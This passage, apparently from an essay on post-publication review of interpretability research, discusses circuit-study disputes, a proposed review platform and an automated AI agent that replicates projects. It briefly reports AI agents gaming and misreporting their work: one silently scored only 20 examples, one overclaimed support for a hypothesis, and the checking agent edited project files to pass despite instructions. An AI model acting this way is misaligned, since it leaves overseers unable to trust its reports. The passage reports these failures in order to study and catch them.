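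Lan and colleagues argue that the review of an interpretability paper should continue after publication. Their main example is a dispute about small networks that had learned group operations. A group operation combines two elements of a set into a third, just as two shuffles of a pack of cards in a row amount to a single shuffle. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explained these networks through matrices that represent the elements, while Stander and colleagues (2024) used cosets, which are shifted copies of a smaller group inside the larger one. Both papers passed peer review, although their conclusions contradicted each other. Wu and colleagues (2025) then showed that both explanations were partly right, but that the results could not be compared directly because the teams had used different methods.

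Peer reviewers approved two incompatible explanations of how a network combines two shuffles of five cards, but the disagreement probably has little to do with narrowing. There are 120 ways to arrange five cards, so the network has only 14,400 possible inputs, and researchers can test them all. If the disagreement came from methods rather than inputs, wider prompts or a held-out split would not have settled it.

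Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where anyone can post replications, criticisms, partial results and failed attempts at any time. Users would debate which practices work and turn the best advice into guidelines that others could revise. Software would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and alert people who follow the claim if one of the assumptions turned out to be false. One of their sample guidelines, on cherry-picking, recommends testing on random or complete portions of the data and reporting the negative cases.

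A place to post failed attempts would help most with selection across studies. A team that found clean circuits for five of 50 behaviours could post short notes on the other 45, which no journal would publish as separate papers. Lan and colleagues hope that researchers will do this if they get public credit for reviews, replications and small contributions. Credit may encourage criticism of other people's papers, which researchers already post on forums. It is less clear why they would write up their own failures, and if only some did, the posted failures would be a selected sample too.

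Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their platform has no users yet and plan to test interest through surveys and workshops. They answer the objection that standards would stifle new ideas by proposing only minimal ones, and compliance shouldn't be taken as proof that a study is good. One of their precedents is MIAME, a 2001 standard for what biologists must report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. Circuit studies could adopt a similar minimum without a new platform.

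Outside researchers already review some interpretability work publicly. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* assessed the evidence for a shared internal space where a model stores intermediate results, and replicated the paper's core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Anthropic's paper isn't a circuit study, but the review shows that outsiders can check work on a company's private models if a suitable open model exists.

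A reader of the IOI paper ran a smaller test of the circuit's algorithm by putting the correct name into a place name, so that Mary and John went to "Mary Park" instead of "Cedar Park". Both names then occur twice, which should defeat the algorithm, but over 128 pairs of prompts, the model's accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 94.5%. The Duplicate Token Heads responded to the extra "Mary" about as strongly as to a repeated subject, so their signal alone doesn't seem to be enough to suppress a name. The reader published the code and asked for corrections, which is roughly what Lan and colleagues want to see more often.

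### Checking papers by running their code

Replication is easier to organise if someone is responsible for it. Lan and colleagues mention Second Look Research, a project that aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research in one place.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, automated part of this work. They built an AI agent on Anthropic's Claude Code that reads a project's report, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results, and tests whether the findings extend to new data or models. They tried it on 30 interpretability projects. People had written ten of these, and AI agents had produced the other 20, half as replications of published studies and half as answers to open questions.

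More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of whether the claims matched the evidence. These rates make the problems look worse than they are, because a project failed a check if any of three runs of the agent reported a failure, and some failures were small, such as repeated code or an error that the next block of code fixed. AI wrote two thirds of the projects, so the rates are also weak evidence about human researchers.

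In one project, an AI agent replicated the study of how GPT-2 predicts acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well its circuit worked. The code had calculated this from only the first 20 examples. The report didn't mention this restriction, and the human expert who evaluated the project missed it. On the full dataset, the correlation was 0.72. Since the restriction made the circuit look slightly worse, the agent was probably saving time rather than looking for a good result.

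Another AI agent concluded that its results strongly supported its hypothesis about the IOI circuit, although the circuit's logit difference was −4.2% of the model's, meaning that on average it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one. Among the projects by people, one lacked the code for two sets of experiments reported in the paper, and another contained a notebook file that would not open.

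Human experts identified 87 problems in the 30 projects. The checking agent found 67 of these and 51 that the experts had missed. When Bai and colleagues didn't let it run code, its agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to about 45%. The experts needed 2.2 hours per project on average, while the agent typically took less than half an hour for projects by AI and about an hour for those by people. The experts were three of the paper's own authors, and each project had only one expert evaluator. In early runs, the agent also sometimes edited a project's files so that it could pass the project, despite instructions not to.

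Readers who run the code can find a restriction that is still in it, such as the limit of 20 examples, but not a template that the researchers deleted before uploading the project. A complete version history would help with deleted templates if the team saved its work before each change.

### What to report about narrowing

A short set of facts would let readers judge most of the effects of narrowing.

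| What to report | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| How many behaviours the team searched for circuits, and how many it left out of the paper | Selection across studies |
| How many versions of the prompts it tried, with the circuit's score on each | Inflated scores |
| The score on new prompts generated after the last change | Inflated scores |
| The reason for each restriction, and whether the team had already seen a circuit | Restrictions chosen for a better result |
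| The share of prompts each restriction removed, and the circuit's score on them | A changed estimand |
| The number of templates, with a separate score for each | A changed estimand hidden by an average |

Researchers glance at many prompts and ideas without studying them, so a team needs a rule for what counts as an attempt. Running a circuit search is a reasonable threshold because software can log every search.

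The disclosure can be brief. A team might write that it searched for circuits for 12 behaviours and presents two of them. For one of these, it tried three sets of prompts, on which the circuits scored 0.61, 0.74 and 0.90. After the second search, it dropped 5 of its 20 templates because their sentences were ambiguous, and the final circuit scores 0.35 on those five. A reader can then calculate that the circuit would score about 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.76 on all 20 templates if they counted equally, and can check whether the five dropped templates are ambiguous.
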